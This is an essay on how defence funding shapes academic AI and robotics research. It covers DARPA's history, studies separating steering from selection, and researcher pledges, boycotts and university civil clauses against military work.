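Claims of uncertainty about military uses are most believable when the research is far from a product. Around 2011 the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne (EPFL) worked on a DARPA project to compress extremely large images. At about the same time, DARPA was developing ARGUS-IS, a drone camera that could watch an area half the size of Manhattan. EPFL told Swissinfo, for its article *A special relationship*, that the research was very fundamental and that it had no information about any link to the camera. DARPA didn't answer Swissinfo's question. EPFL may well have been unaware of any link, but it could still have told the public that its sponsor was building cameras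 that produced such images.

Researchers also describe military uses that they learn about only later. In Swissinfo's *Swiss researchers warn about autonomous weapons*, Scaramuzza recalled his team's shock at a promotional film for Lanius, an armed drone from the Israeli company Elbit Systems that finds its own way through buildings. He said Elbit used similar algorithms, that his lab had no contact with the company, and that he condemned any military application of his technology. He also admitted that anyone can read his papers and that staff may move to arms companies.

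Scaramuzza also described his DARPA-funded work as purely primary research, although DARPA called Fast Lightweight Autonomy an "applied research program". Both descriptions could be right, because one team can do basic work within an applied programme. Swiss officials told Swissinfo that export controls do not cover "basic scientific research", so a university that describes a project this way avoids having to seek a permit. Widder (2024), in *Basic Research, Lethal Effects*, argues that the label also lets researchers avoid moral questions about their work. A university that relies on the label should at least check it against the sponsor's description.

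Conferences could avoid much of the argument about motives by asking authors which uses the sponsor named in its funding call, a narrower question than the one NeurIPS asks. For the Penn drones, the answer would have fit in one sentence. Authors could answer without predicting the future or admitting to anything, and readers could check what they wrote.

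## Whether defence funding changes what labs study

Vijay Kumar's laboratory at the University of Pennsylvania had been flying quadcopters for years before DARPA paid it $5.5 million to make them fly faster indoors. The money may have changed what the lab studied, or it may have paid for research the lab would have done anyway. In the dispute over defence funding, professors who say their work would have happened without DoD assume that the money hardly affected its direction, while critics who say that military money militarises science assume that it changes what labs study.

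A defence funder can change what researchers study (steering) or choose researchers who already study the subject (selection). Either can produce a lab with a military grant and a long list of papers on drones, so you can't tell from the list which one happened. Telling them apart requires working out what the lab would have studied without the grant.

A funder can also change what a field studies without any professor changing topic. Suppose an agency funds three professors who already work on drones, and each uses the money to train ten doctoral students who would otherwise have worked on factory robots. The field then has thirty more drone researchers than it would have had.

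### How a funder could steer research

Defence agencies can influence a lab's research in several ways:

- They choose the topics. In November 2025 DoD announced that it would focus on six "critical technology areas", according to Pyati, in *How Universities Shaped Artificial Intelligence to Support National Defense*, an article for the Association of American Universities. Labs outside those areas will probably find fewer calls to answer.
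- Programme managers can discourage an idea at the white-paper stage. DoD then chooses among the full proposals by relevance as well as scientific merit, according to GAO's *Defense Research* (1990), from the audit office of the US Congress.
- Milestones favour methods that will work by the deadline. A team that has to fly at 20 metres per second next year will probably improve the navigation software it has rather than try a new approach that may fail.
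- Benchmarks, which are shared tests that give every system a score, draw researchers towards whatever the test measures.
- Doctoral students often take their topic from the grant that pays them, and some later start their own labs on the same subject.
- A lab with salaries to pay may accept a new direction to keep its sponsor, as some of Kuipers's colleagues did.

Dependence is the hardest of these to measure. *Spurring Science*, a CSET study (Schoeberl and Dohmen, 2023), found that most recipients of federal AI grants had won more than one, but that the share of repeat recipients across all subjects was higher, at 70%. By this measure, AI researchers rely on repeat grants less than other scientists do. However, these figures can't distinguish a lab that needs its next grant from one that is good at winning them.

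### What DoD asks academics to do

*Basic Research, Lethal Effects* is the most detailed study of DoD's funding calls to AI researchers. Widder wrote it with Sireesh Gururaja, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon, and Lucy Suchman, the anthropologist who had worried in 1987 about legitimising military funding. They started with 46,175 calls from the US government's grants website. Of the 9,292 that came from DoD, they kept the 7,187 in PDF format, which were issued between late 2007 and late 2023.

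They made these documents searchable and used a statistical model to sort passages by theme. They also grouped calls whose titles differed by only a few characters, such as the year, so they could follow the same programme over time. They then read selected calls closely. They describe the results as indicative, so the study shows what some calls contain but not how common each feature is.

In its 2024 call for the Vannevar Bush Faculty Fellowship, DoD invited "ambitious 'blue sky' research" with no specific application in mind, but required the work to relate to "long-term national security needs". It also hoped for new military capabilities and students trained "for the defense workforce". Some basic-research calls were more specific about applications. The Army Research Office told historically Black colleges and universities that research on laser-based remote sensing could support "field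 artillery targeting".

DoD clearly wants military benefits from research that it labels basic, but this is weaker evidence than it may seem that its funding changes what researchers study. A mathematician could satisfy the fellowship's security requirement with a paragraph in the proposal and then do the mathematics as planned. The artillery call would be harder to satisfy this way, although a researcher who already worked on laser sensing would not have to change much.

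Widder and colleagues also found a recurring pattern in DoD's calls, which they name "one small problem". DoD praises a technique, points out a limitation that matters in military settings, and asks for research to remove it. In 2011, for example, DoD described game theory as a model of "emotionless geniuses" when it needed to predict ordinary people with emotions. In 2021 it praised the "dramatic success" of reinforcement learning, or learning by trial and error, at chess and Go, but doubted that it would work on practical problems. Researchers who answer such a call can keep their technique but have to apply it to a different problem. This is probably the most plausible kind of steering in the study, because it asks so little of the researcher. But many academics would have wanted to remove these limitations anyway, since a method that only works in board games is of little use to civilians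 either.

The researchers found a sharper change in DoD's attitude to deep learning. In calls from 2017 and 2018, DoD wrote of deep learning's "crippling fragility" and argued that it needed too much data to control military systems. Several calls barred applicants from using it. From about 2020, DoD treated the spread of deep learning as inevitable but still listed many of the same weaknesses. By 2024 the Bush fellowship mentioned AI in its topics on applied mathematics, neuroscience and materials science. The neuroscience topic changed the most. In 2016 it was about helping soldiers cope with sleep loss and information overload, and recover from brain injuries. In later years DoD mainly wanted brain research to inspire new kinds of AI.

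Deep learning had already taken over much of academic computer vision by 2017, so DoD was following academics here. Widder and colleagues found that other techniques also appeared in its calls shortly after becoming prominent in universities. In one case, a social science programme's topic changed from "belief formation" to "belief propagation", the name of a then-popular algorithm. They call this relationship "mutual enlistment", because academics' promises shape what DoD asks for and DoD's needs shape the problems academics take on.

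If DoD asks for what academics already want to do, it is mostly selecting researchers, and it is hard to argue that it sets their agenda. But when a large funder adopts a fashionable topic, that topic lasts longer and attracts more people, to the detriment of less fashionable ideas. The funder can also choose which fashionable topics to support and attach a military problem to them.

Widder and colleagues studied calls for proposals, not awards or results, and they note that research on the awards would deepen the work. A call can attract no good proposals, and a funded lab can depart from its proposal. Schoeberl and Dohmen's grant figures fill a little of this gap. More than 30% of DARPA's grants between 2017 and May 2023 were for AI. But the US government as a whole awarded about 3,200 AI grants a year over this period, with no upward trend, even as DoD went from barring deep learning in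 some calls to embracing it. DoD's change in attitude may have affected the purpose of AI grants more than their number.

### Early AI and the Mansfield Amendment

DARPA's terms for funding AI changed several times. *Funding a Revolution* (1999), the National Research Council's history of US government support for computing, covers the early decades. The field was small before 1962. The Rockefeller Foundation gave $7,500 towards the 1956 Dartmouth summer workshop where AI got its start, and around 1960 an internal IBM report argued strongly against broad support for the subject. DARPA's new computing office then turned a few small projects into a large field. Without that office, many of the students who joined the early AI laboratories would probably have worked on something else.

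DARPA did much less to direct the work. Licklider justified AI as a route to better military command systems, but he and his successors defined it broadly. Researchers such as McCarthy, Minsky and Newell could therefore treat their work as "essentially unfettered" by immediate applications for the first 10 to 15 years. MIT's Project MAC spent about a third of its budget on AI, with few specific objectives. The Stanford Research Institute set out to build machines that could gather information in a "hostile environment", and produced Shakey, a slow indoor robot whose planning software influenced AI research for decades. The National Research Council's account relies partly on interviews with leaders of the main AI centres, who benefited from DARPA's support and may remember it fondly.

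In 1969 the Mansfield Amendment barred DoD from funding any research project without a "direct and apparent relationship to a specific military function or operation". If DoD had been paying for a lot of unrelated science, the rule should have ended many projects or forced researchers to change them.

The evidence suggests that the amendment changed less than its wording implied. *Department of Defense R&D in the University*, a study of Stanford's military contracts, found that it did not significantly affect the work there. Most of the contracts active in February 1971 were older than the amendment and already met its test. GAO had recently criticised the Air Force for supporting some basic research that was not closely related to its mission. When DoD reviewed its projects after the amendment, the deputy defence secretary said the new rule represented no change.

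The Stanford result may mean that the test was easy to pass, because an official who wants to keep a project can usually think of a military function for it. Critics of military funding can also take the result as proof that the research had been military all along. A year later, Congress loosened the wording, so that the defence secretary needed only to believe that research had a potential relationship to a military function. *Resurgent Militarism in Academia*, by the radical scientists' organisation Science for the People, describes a larger effect, with some military work moving out of universities for a time. It also covers the campus protests of the period, which pushed in the same direction.

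George Heilmeier, who became DARPA's director in 1975 and pressed AI researchers to say what their work would do for the armed forces, probably had more to do with the cuts to AI research in the 1970s than the amendment did. People often blame the amendment, but the timing does not fit very well, because the National Research Council's estimate of 10 to 15 years puts the end of the easy period between 1972 and 1977. DARPA's decisions could also end a line of research that was meeting its targets. Its speech recognition programme, begun in 1971, called for a system that could handle about 1,000 words with less than 10% error. A Carnegie Mellon system called Harpy met the goal in 1976, but DARPA did not fund the follow-on programme the researchers wanted.

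### Strategic Computing

DARPA made its most open attempt to steer academic AI in 1983, when it announced the Strategic Computing programme. It planned to spend $600 million in the first five years, and spent roughly $1 billion over a decade. DARPA picked three military applications: a self-driving vehicle for the Army, an electronic assistant for fighter pilots, and a system to help the Navy manage battles at sea. DARPA intended these to set the requirements for research on vision, speech, reasoning and faster computers, much of it in universities.

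In 1984, Suchman, Severo Ornstein and Brian Smith, all members of Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, were already arguing that no amount of AI could make a computer reliable in situations its designers had not foreseen, which are common in war. They worried more about the danger of relying on such systems than about the effect on universities.

The self-driving vehicle is the best of the three applications for studying whether defence funding changes what labs study. The arms company Martin Marietta built it, while Carnegie Mellon and the University of Maryland worked on the vision software. DARPA lost interest in the vehicle in the late 1980s, but Carnegie Mellon kept building self-driving cars and trucks. In 1995 one of its minivans steered itself for about 98% of a drive across the United States. A decade later the university built Crusher for DARPA and the Army. The programme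 therefore seems to have affected Carnegie Mellon's robotics research long after the original grants ended.

However, DARPA chose Carnegie Mellon because it already had strong groups in vision and mobile robots. Researchers elsewhere were also interested in self-driving vehicles. In 1987 a van built by Ernst Dickmanns's group in Munich drove itself along an empty motorway at 96 kilometres per hour, and European carmakers soon began a large research programme of their own. Dickmanns worked at the German armed forces' university, so his group's work wasn't purely civil either. Researchers would probably have studied self-driving cars without DARPA, but Carnegie Mellon might have started later, on a smaller scale, and with less interest in rough ground.

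Strategic Computing's effect on the whole field is harder to judge. The National Research Council says DARPA shifted its support from fundamental research at a few centres to applied research with military uses, and concludes that the shift both reflected and motivated changes in AI. Researchers were becoming more interested in practical systems for their own reasons, and companies had begun to sell such systems.

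### Benchmarks in language research

Funders can also steer how researchers work without changing their subject. Gururaja, Bertsch and colleagues, including Widder, studied this in natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with text and speech. For *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* (2023), they interviewed 26 researchers, 69% of them in universities, between November 2022 and May 2023 about how the field had changed.

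Senior researchers remembered a small community funded by "patient money" from DARPA, which required no deliverables. People judged a system by watching a demonstration. One researcher recalled that the performance metric was roughly how astonished people were that a machine could do the task at all.

Benchmarks became central in the late 1990s and early 2000s. The 1993 release of the Penn Treebank, a large collection of sentences with their grammar marked by hand, was an important step because it let everyone test programs on the same text. DARPA later made scores a condition of funding. One interviewee attributed this to Anthony Tether, who became DARPA's director in 2001, and summed up his approach as "show me the metrics". Others named earlier programme managers, and DARPA had been running shared evaluations of speech and language systems since the 1980s, so Tether may have tightened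 an existing practice rather than started a new one.

The interviewees disagreed sharply about the results. Some said the emphasis on scores had held back ideas that did not do well immediately, including neural networks, which were out of favour until about 2011. Others said benchmarks had brought researchers together and helped the field drop elegant methods that didn't work. Both could be right, because a yearly test is good at showing which of two existing methods is better but penalises a method that needs ten years to mature. If the critics are right about neural networks, DARPA's insistence on measurable progress slowed the technology that DoD now wants most.

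Some of the change would have happened without DARPA. Several interviewees traced benchmarks to methods from statistics and machine learning, or to the field's growth. About 700 people published at its main conferences in 1980, and almost 18,000 did in 2022. In a community that size, researchers can't judge one another's work by reputation alone. Companies have also strongly influenced methods. In 2021, 47% of papers in the field's main archive cited BERT, a language model from Google.

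The interviews are a good source on how recipients experienced the funding, but a weaker one on its effects. The interviewees were recalling events from decades earlier, most worked in North America, and all had at least three publications, so people who left the field because DARPA stopped funding their ideas are likely to be missing. But the interviewees were specific about what DARPA required and roughly when, and the use of scores did spread through the field. This is stronger evidence that funding steered research than a military phrase in a funding call. It concerns how researchers worked and what counted as success, and doesn't show that they took up more military subjects.

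### What economists have measured

Economists have mostly asked instead whether public research money adds to other research or replaces it. Moretti, Steinwender and van Reenen (2025), in *The Intellectual Spoils of War?*, used data on industries in OECD countries, which are mostly rich, and on individual French companies. Because governments tend to support industries that are already doing well, which makes a simple comparison misleading, the economists used the changes in each industry's funding predicted by defence research spending, which rises and falls largely for political and military reasons.

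One study found that when government-funded research in an industry rises by 10%, companies increase their own research spending by 5% to 6%. The extra research also raised productivity, and companies in the same industry in other countries did more research.

This is good evidence that defence money doesn't merely replace private research, but it does not settle whether the money steers research. The study covered companies, not universities, and measured how much they spent rather than what they studied. Companies that do more research in an industry because the government has spent defence money there are arguably being drawn towards the military's priorities. Skilled engineers are scarce, so some of those doing the extra research may have come from other kinds of work.

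Studies of American civil funding are closer to the question. In *The Elasticity of Science* (2020), the economist Kyle Myers studied how biomedical researchers responded when the National Institutes of Health (NIH) offered money for particular topics. He found that it took a large amount of expected funding to persuade a scientist to change topic even slightly. If roboticists are similar, an ordinary defence grant would move few established professors very far, and most of what looks like steering among them would be funders choosing people who already work on the topics they want. Students have invested much less in a subject, so a grant should influence them more.

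*Cutting the Innovation Engine* (Babina, He and colleagues, 2023) linked grants at 22 American universities to researchers' later output to study the effects of large, temporary federal cuts in narrow fields. Affected researchers published less, and the lost papers tended to be better and more basic than average. They also took out more patents, often of lower quality, partly because some turned to companies for money. So the source of funding changed the kind of work they did. Presumably a robotics lab that replaced a lost military grant with company money would also change direction, and not necessarily towards more open research.

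Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues (2019) estimated that an extra $10 million of NIH money leads companies to file about 2.7 more patents. They compared research areas whose funding differed because of quirks in NIH's rules for ranking proposals, rather than because one area was more promising. No comparable study appears to exist for DoD's grants to AI and robotics labs.

### Michigan and Los Alamos

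The University of Michigan plans to build a $1.25 billion computing centre with Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons and belongs to the Department of Energy, not DoD. Joy Rohde, a historian at the university, criticised the plan in an August 2026 policy brief, *What happens when universities partner with weapons labs?* She argues that the partnership will draw scientific computing at Michigan towards questions of interest to the nuclear weapons programme.

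Los Alamos would have 85% of the floor space, mostly for weapons research, and Michigan's researchers would have the other 15%. The university is to provide $850 million and Los Alamos $300 million, and the state of Michigan has granted $100 million. The university's share is a very large commitment to one kind of computing, but Rohde exaggerates in writing that it would dwarf the university's investment in all its other research. The money would cover a building and its equipment over several years, while the university spends about $700 million of its own money on research every year.

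Rohde's main evidence is historical. From 1946 the university ran the Willow Run Laboratories, a mostly classified military research centre at a former bomber plant. In the 1950s, to build closer ties with the campus, it set aside $250,000 from a battlefield surveillance contract for professors' basic research. Psychologists and psychiatrists described their studies of stress and group problem-solving as relevant to surveillance systems, and philosophers reworked their theories of logic to fit. Defence sponsors called this common practice "painting projects blue".

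Describing a project in military terms, or "painting it blue", does not always mean that funding changed the research. A psychologist who studied stress in the same way before and after a grant changed only the description, whereas philosophers who changed their theories changed the research itself. Rohde treats both as signs that military money redirects research, but the new descriptions alone would be just as consistent with funders choosing researchers whose work already suited them.

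Rohde's figures on physics are more persuasive. By 1949 DoD and the Atomic Energy Commission, which then ran the nuclear weapons programme, supplied 96% of federal money for university research in the physical sciences and engineering. By the mid-1960s three-quarters of new physics PhDs were in nuclear or solid-state physics, which those agencies funded most generously, while many physicists looked down on cosmology. Some students would have chosen these subjects anyway, since both were exciting and led to jobs in industry, but such a large concentration is hard to explain without the agencies' funding.

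Military agencies have less influence over computer science today, when they supply less than half of its federal funding. Rohde points out that cuts to NSF and NIH put more pressure on researchers to fit their questions to whatever funding remains. This would make defence funding more likely to steer research even if defence agencies didn't change their calls for proposals.

How much the new centre would steer research at Michigan depends on how closely its university and Los Alamos halves work together. Officials say that faculty research will be separate from the weapons work, and that the university will probably not know what Los Alamos does in its half. Complete separation would limit the influence on professors, but the university would then be paying for a centre that does little for its own teaching and research. However, the two institutions plan joint projects and student training,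 and the university has already hired Los Alamos scientists as joint faculty. These ties are the most likely way for the centre to influence what professors study. Patrick Fitch, a deputy director at Los Alamos, has described a "loop" in which national security money supports basic science, which then helps with nuclear weapons.

Rohde wants the university to disclose what research the centre will do and how much of it will be secret, and to hold a binding deliberation that includes staff, students and local people. Instead, the university's governing board approved the project on 19 November (Allnutt, 2026, *University of Michigan regents approve $785 million Los Alamos computing center project*) by a vote of 7–1 (Giella, 2026, *Michigan community vows to fight back against billion dollar "data center"*). The one opponent, Paul Brown, had objected to how the university treated local residents,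 not to the project's effect on research. Los Alamos has not yet committed any money, and a spokesperson said the classified centre was not in its parent agency's budget plans for the coming years. The centre is due to open in 2031, so there is time to record what Michigan's computing researchers study now and compare it with what they study later.

### A study that could separate steering from selection

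A good study would need to follow both labs that got defence money and labs that did not. Researchers could take one DoD call, for example on robot swarms, and compare labs that won an award, labs that narrowly missed one, and labs with similar earlier papers that never applied. They would measure what share of each lab's papers were about swarms for several years before and after the call.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that swarms make up 20% of the work in all three groups at the start. Five years later the share is 50% among the winners, 40% among the labs that narrowly missed out, and 25% among those that never applied. The five-point rise in the last group is a reasonable estimate of the general trend. The ten-point gap between winners and near-winners is the effect of the money, and so measures steering. If both had reached 40%, the award would have selected labs that were moving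 towards swarms anyway.

The other gap, between the near-winners and the labs that never applied, is harder to interpret because the near-winners may already have planned to work on swarms, or the call may have persuaded them to start. A sudden change in DoD's priorities would help distinguish these explanations, because labs couldn't have planned for it. The November 2025 announcement of six critical technology areas might be such a change if it surprised researchers.

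The study should also compare proposals with the papers that followed. If a lab's proposals become more military but its papers stay the same, it is describing the same research in military terms to win funding. Raters who don't know which labs won grants should judge whether the papers changed in subject, method or test conditions, since a lab could keep studying navigation but begin testing it only in mock battlefields. To measure the effect on students, researchers would need to track dissertation topics and first jobs for perhaps ten years, including after the grant ended.

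The main obstacle is that DoD does not publish the proposals it rejects, so researchers would need its cooperation, as economists have had from NIH. Programme managers also have so much discretion that there is not always a clear line between winners and near-winners. Researchers could instead study what happens when managers leave. DARPA's managers change often, mostly for reasons unrelated to any particular lab, and their successors may have different interests. If labs change topic when their manager leaves, while similar labs whose manager stays do not, the funder was probably influencing what they studied.

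The 2017 and 2018 calls that barred deep learning would be a good place to start, because DoD was then asking for methods that much of the field was moving away from. If the labs that won those awards were still using other methods years later, while labs that narrowly missed out had switched to deep learning, selection would be unlikely to explain the difference.

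## Whether pledges, boycotts and civil clauses hold

Researchers who worry that a grant will gradually change their work can decide in advance what they will refuse and say so publicly. Some sign pledges not to do certain military work, and others boycott an institution until it makes a promise of its own. Universities can adopt civil clauses, and governments can limit research money to civil projects.

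People who made these commitments have rarely broken them openly. More often the wording allowed the work they wanted to do, or the people in charge later changed the rule. Signatories can also keep their word while others do the work they refused.

### "Star Wars" money, 1985–86

In March 1983 President Reagan proposed a defence against nuclear missiles, which became the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), called "Star Wars" by critics. In spring 1985 the programme's science office began recruiting academics and soon had about 3,000 inquiries. Physicists at Cornell and the University of Illinois feared that the programme would use this interest to win over Congress, so they drafted a pledge.

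The signatories promised "neither to solicit nor accept SDI funds", according to the text published by the American Physical Society. They called the programme "ill conceived and dangerous" and argued that taking part would lend it their universities' good names. The promise was easy to check because it concerned only money from a single funder, but anyone who broke it risked only the disapproval of colleagues.

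By May 1986 about 6,500 professors, researchers and graduate students had signed the pledge, including more than half the professors in the country's 20 leading physics departments. In *Scientists vow to spurn 'star wars'* (1985), a report on the Princeton signatories in the New Zealand newspaper The Press, the physicist Elliott Lieb said that refusing the money would probably hurt individual researchers. A junior colleague, Peter Meyers, pointed out that other research money was getting tight.

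Computer scientists had their own objection to SDI, which would have needed an enormous piece of software that nobody could test in a real nuclear war. The software engineer David Parnas, who had long worked with the Navy, resigned from an SDI advisory panel over this in 1985. Later that year an assistant professor at Berkeley circulated a petition, reproduced in *Statement on Star Wars, UC Berkeley CS Division, 1985*, in which colleagues called SDI "technically dubious and politically unwise".

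Most signatories seem to have kept the pledge. For many this was probably easy, since their subjects had little relevance to SDI. The programme still found people to do its research. Physics Today (1986) reported that Brookhaven National Laboratory had begun two SDI projects, worth $4 million and $11.5 million, and that SDI funding had grown at Argonne National Laboratory. Congress gave SDI less than Reagan asked for, but still more than $3 billion a year in the late 1980s. The pledge may have contributed to the shortfall, but Congress also faced a large deficit.

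The Union of Concerned Scientists, which opposed SDI, hired a polling company to telephone 549 physicists chosen at random from the American Physical Society's directory. The physicists opposed the programme by nearly two to one, according to Physics Today (1986). So the pledge's signatories were not an unusual minority in opposing SDI, although the poll isn't evidence that the pledge changed anyone's mind.

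About 7,000 members of the American Mathematical Society later voted, nearly twice the usual number, and 57% backed a resolution that the society would not support SDI, as the journalist Seth Shulman reported in *Math Society Votes Down Funding by SDI, Military*. The resolution told people representing the society not to seek SDI money for mathematics, but it did not bind members in their own research.

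Jack Ruina, an MIT professor who had run ARPA in the early 1960s, thought the campaign put academic freedom at risk. In *SDI Boycott Violates Academic Freedom*, he shared the signatories' concern about SDI's goals but urged "extreme caution" about restricting university research or putting pressure on colleagues. His objection applies most strongly to a rule that binds a whole university. The pledge was voluntary, but an untenured physicist in a department where most professors had signed may not have felt entirely free to refuse.

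### Pledges on lethal autonomous weapons

The campaign among AI researchers against lethal autonomous weapons began in 2015 with an open letter asking governments to ban offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, published it with the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies. More than 1,000 scientists and business leaders signed, according to IFLScience, a science news site. The signatories made no pledge about their own research.

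Signatories of the Future of Life Institute's July 2018 pledge said they would "neither participate in nor support" lethal autonomous weapons, from development to use. They presented this as a standard to hold themselves to while international laws were lacking, as Fortune (2018) reported. The Future of Life Institute (2018) counted over 160 companies and organisations, including University College London and Google DeepMind, and 2,400 individuals from 90 countries. DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, also signed. So did Jeff Dean, then Google's head of AI research, according to Open Forum's *Tech leaders sign global pledge against autonomous weapons*.

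No committee checked whether signatories kept the pledge, and breaking it carried no penalty. It also allowed a lot of military work, including software like Project Maven's, as long as people made the final decisions. UCL could join the UK's Defence Universities Alliance in 2026 without breaking the pledge, because the alliance covers defence research in general.

### Google's reversal

DeepMind's signature became harder to reconcile with the business of its owner, Google, which had not signed the pledge. In June 2018, after its staff protested against Project Maven, Google published AI principles that ruled out weapons and some kinds of surveillance. The Next Web reports that in December 2022, with the principles still in force, Google won a share of a DoD cloud-computing contract worth up to $9 billion. It also reports that Google deleted the passage on weapons and surveillance in February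 2025, citing global competition over AI, and that by December 2025 its Gemini model was powering a chatbot service for DoD staff.

In late April 2026, Google agreed to let DoD use Gemini inside classified networks for "any lawful purpose", according to Fortune (2026). US law does not ban autonomous weapons, so the phrase could cover them, even though DeepMind had promised not to support that use. The contract contains language about autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, but legal experts quoted in The Decoder's *Google signs AI deal with the Pentagon* said this had no legal weight, because Google has no right to veto the government's decisions. Google also agreed to adjust its safety filters at the government's request.

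Critics can reasonably say that supplying a model on these terms supports autonomous weapons. Google can reply that the model has many other uses and that nobody has shown that such a weapon uses it. The OECD's *Google DeepMind Researcher Resigns Over Unrestricted Pentagon AI Deal* (2026) classed the contract as a hazard, not an incident, because there were no reports of actual harm. The pledge can't settle the argument because it did not define "support", and outsiders are unlikely to learn how the model is used on a classified network.

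The reversal met resistance inside Google, where more than 600 employees signed a letter against classified work, according to Semafor's *Google staff protest AI-Pentagon deal* (2026). They argued that harmful uses could otherwise occur "without our knowledge or the power to stop them" (quoted in Quartz, 2026). Google signed the Pentagon deal anyway, and DeepMind's British staff began campaigning to form a union.

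Turner, the DeepMind researcher whose resignation the OECD recorded, gave a fuller account in *Why I left Google DeepMind* (2026). Senior managers had insisted that Google would not sign such a deal, and Turner left when it did. In a note added in August 2026, Turner wrote that Dean had since left Google too, "honoring his pledge". The pledge did not stop Google from signing the deal, but if it is why Dean left, it still affected what a very senior signatory was willing to do eight years after he signed it.

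A company can also be worse off for keeping such a promise than for dropping it. Anthropic, another AI company, fell out with DoD because it would not allow its models to be used for autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. DoD then designated the company a supply-chain risk, and a federal appeals court upheld the designation in September 2026. Google won more defence business after deleting its own promise.

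### Six robot makers

In October 2022 six robotics organisations made a narrower promise not to weaponise their "advanced-mobility general-purpose robots" or the software behind them, or to support others in doing so, according to Michigan Tech (2022). Four of the six grew out of university research: Boston Dynamics from MIT, Agility Robotics from Oregon State University, ANYbotics from ETH Zurich and Clearpath Robotics from the University of Waterloo. The others were Unitree, a Chinese maker of robot dogs, and Open Robotics, which maintained the free robot software that many academic labs use.

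Open Robotics wrote in *General Purpose Robots Should Not Be Weaponized* (2022) that it had discussed weaponization with the other companies over the course of a year. Robotics 24/7 reported in *Major Robotics Vendors Sign Letter Denouncing Weaponizing General-Purpose Robots* that customers had already been modifying robots without permission, and that videos showed some of the results, including changes to Boston Dynamics' robot dog, Spot. The companies also had a commercial reason to keep their promise, because a warehouse or hospital is less likely to welcome a robot that people associate with machine guns.

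None of the six signatories appears to have sold an armed robot since the pledge, although outsiders can't easily check this. Others have armed similar robots. Within two months, Michigan Tech added a note about a different Chinese company, which had mounted a machine gun on a robot dog that a drone could drop into place. In 2023, US Marines tested a rocket launcher on a robot dog that the trade press identified as a Unitree model. Ghost Robotics, founded by University of Pennsylvania researchers, did not sign the pledge and had already shown a robot dog carrying a rifle in 2021.

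The promise about software is particularly hard to make effective. Open Robotics could refuse to help an arms company, but anyone can download its code, and the US Army has built a military version of it.

### The KAIST boycott

In February 2018 KAIST, South Korea's leading science and technology university, opened a Research Center for the Convergence of National Defense and Artificial Intelligence with Hanwha Systems, an arms company. The Future of Life Institute (2018) quoted press reports that the centre would help develop weapons able to find and destroy targets without human control, and added that Hanwha made cluster munitions and an autonomous sentry gun.

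In the *Open Letter to Professor Sung-Chul Shin, President of KAIST* (2018), more than 50 AI and robotics researchers from 30 countries threatened a boycott, organised by Walsh, of every part of the university. They would not visit it, host its staff or contribute to its projects, Crowder (2018) reported in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. The boycott would last until Shin assured them that the centre would not develop autonomous weapons "lacking meaningful human control".

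KAIST's president, Sung-Chul Shin, almost immediately gave the assurance the boycotting researchers wanted. In Times Higher Education's *Korean university warned of boycott over 'killer robot' fears*, he denied that KAIST intended to build lethal autonomous weapons and repeated the researchers' phrase about human control. He said the centre would work on logistics, unmanned navigation and aviation training.

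The Korea Times (2018) gave a fuller list of four main tasks, including an AI-based command system, navigation for an unmanned submarine and software for tracking objects. Walsh told journalists that Shin's reply left "some questions unanswered", and doubted that people could keep meaningful control of a submarine underwater, where communication is difficult.

Walsh and the other signatories nevertheless ended the boycott within days. The 56 researchers promised to visit KAIST and work with its staff again, according to the South China Morning Post's *Boycott ends after South Korean university pledges to not build 'killer robots'*. Walsh cited the university's "clear commitment" in Times Higher Education's *Korean university 'killer robots' boycott called off*.

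The boycott ended quickly because the researchers had asked for little. KAIST did not have to close the centre, stop working with Hanwha, drop object tracking or let anyone inspect its work. The threat was serious for a university that wants foreign partners and visitors, and it was credible because each signatory could carry out their part by turning down an invitation.

It is much less clear whether KAIST kept its promise. It adopted a code of ethics for AI and kept its links with Hanwha, whose parent group agreed in 2021 to pay for a joint space research centre. It has continued to do defence research, but there appears to be no independent public account of what the AI centre has produced. If Shin was telling the truth about KAIST's plans, the boycott may not have changed any projects, but it did get a university with close ties to an arms company to accept publicly that some weapons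 research was off limits.

### Japan's Science Council

In 1950 the Science Council of Japan declared that the country's scientists, many of whom had worked for the armed forces in the Second World War, would never do research "for war purposes". In 1967, after news that the US Army had paid for research and a conference in Japan, it changed the wording to "for military purposes". *Academic Research for Defense* (Nishiyama, 2021) sets out both statements.

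The defence ministry tested this position in 2015 by offering grants for basic research to universities, companies and research institutes. According to Nishiyama's summary of the scheme's rules, the ministry promised that it would not classify the results as secret and that its programme officers would not interfere in the research. The Council's *Statement on Research for Military Security* (2017) nevertheless reaffirmed the two earlier statements, criticised the degree of government involvement in the scheme, and asked universities to set up their own procedures for reviewing such research.

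The Council can't punish a university or a professor, but some universities acted on what it wrote. In 2018 Hokkaido University gave up a grant for research on reducing the drag on ships. The ministry counted 58 applications from universities in 2015, 23 in 2016, 12 in 2018 and nine in 2020, while the scheme's budget grew from ¥300 million to around ¥10 billion a year.

The biggest fall in university applications came before the 2017 statement. The Council and many campuses were already debating the scheme in 2016, which may have put people off. Some professors may also have decided that applying wasn't worth the effort, because the first round had funded only nine of 109 applications from all kinds of organisations. But universities were still staying away by 2020, when the scheme had far more money, and that is hard to explain without the Council's position and the local rules that followed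 it.

The effect has since faded. Academic institutions submitted 44 applications in fiscal 2024 and a record 123 of the 340 submitted in fiscal 2025, according to the recruitment site AcademicJobs. Tight university budgets and fear of China, North Korea and Russia probably contributed. The Council had softened its language by 2022, when its president told the government that scientists could no longer neatly separate civil research from research with military uses.

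A law passed in June 2025 also changed the Council from a state body into a separate corporation in October 2026. The government said this would make it more independent. Japan Press Weekly's *Gov't, with aim to promote military research, intends to alter SCJ* (2025), which carries the view of the Japanese Communist Party's newspaper, argued that the purpose was to promote military research. The law can't explain the rise in applications, which began earlier, but it may make another statement like the one in 2017 less likely. The Asahi Shimbun reported a government plan to build separate, more secure facilities at universities for defence-related research.

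### German civil clauses and Bavaria's ban

The University of Bremen adopted Germany's first civil clause in 1986, when its academic senate rejected any part in research with military uses or aims. About 70 German universities and colleges now have one, according to Goessner (2024), a critic of Bavaria's law. The state of Bremen has required civil clauses by law since 2015, while North Rhine-Westphalia introduced a requirement in 2014 and removed it five years later.

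Civil clauses vary, but tend to be broad and lack penalties. A university committee usually decides what counts as military, and may have to rely on the professor's own description of the project. If a professor says a drone navigation project is for inspecting bridges, the committee has little reason to object, even if an arms company could use the results.

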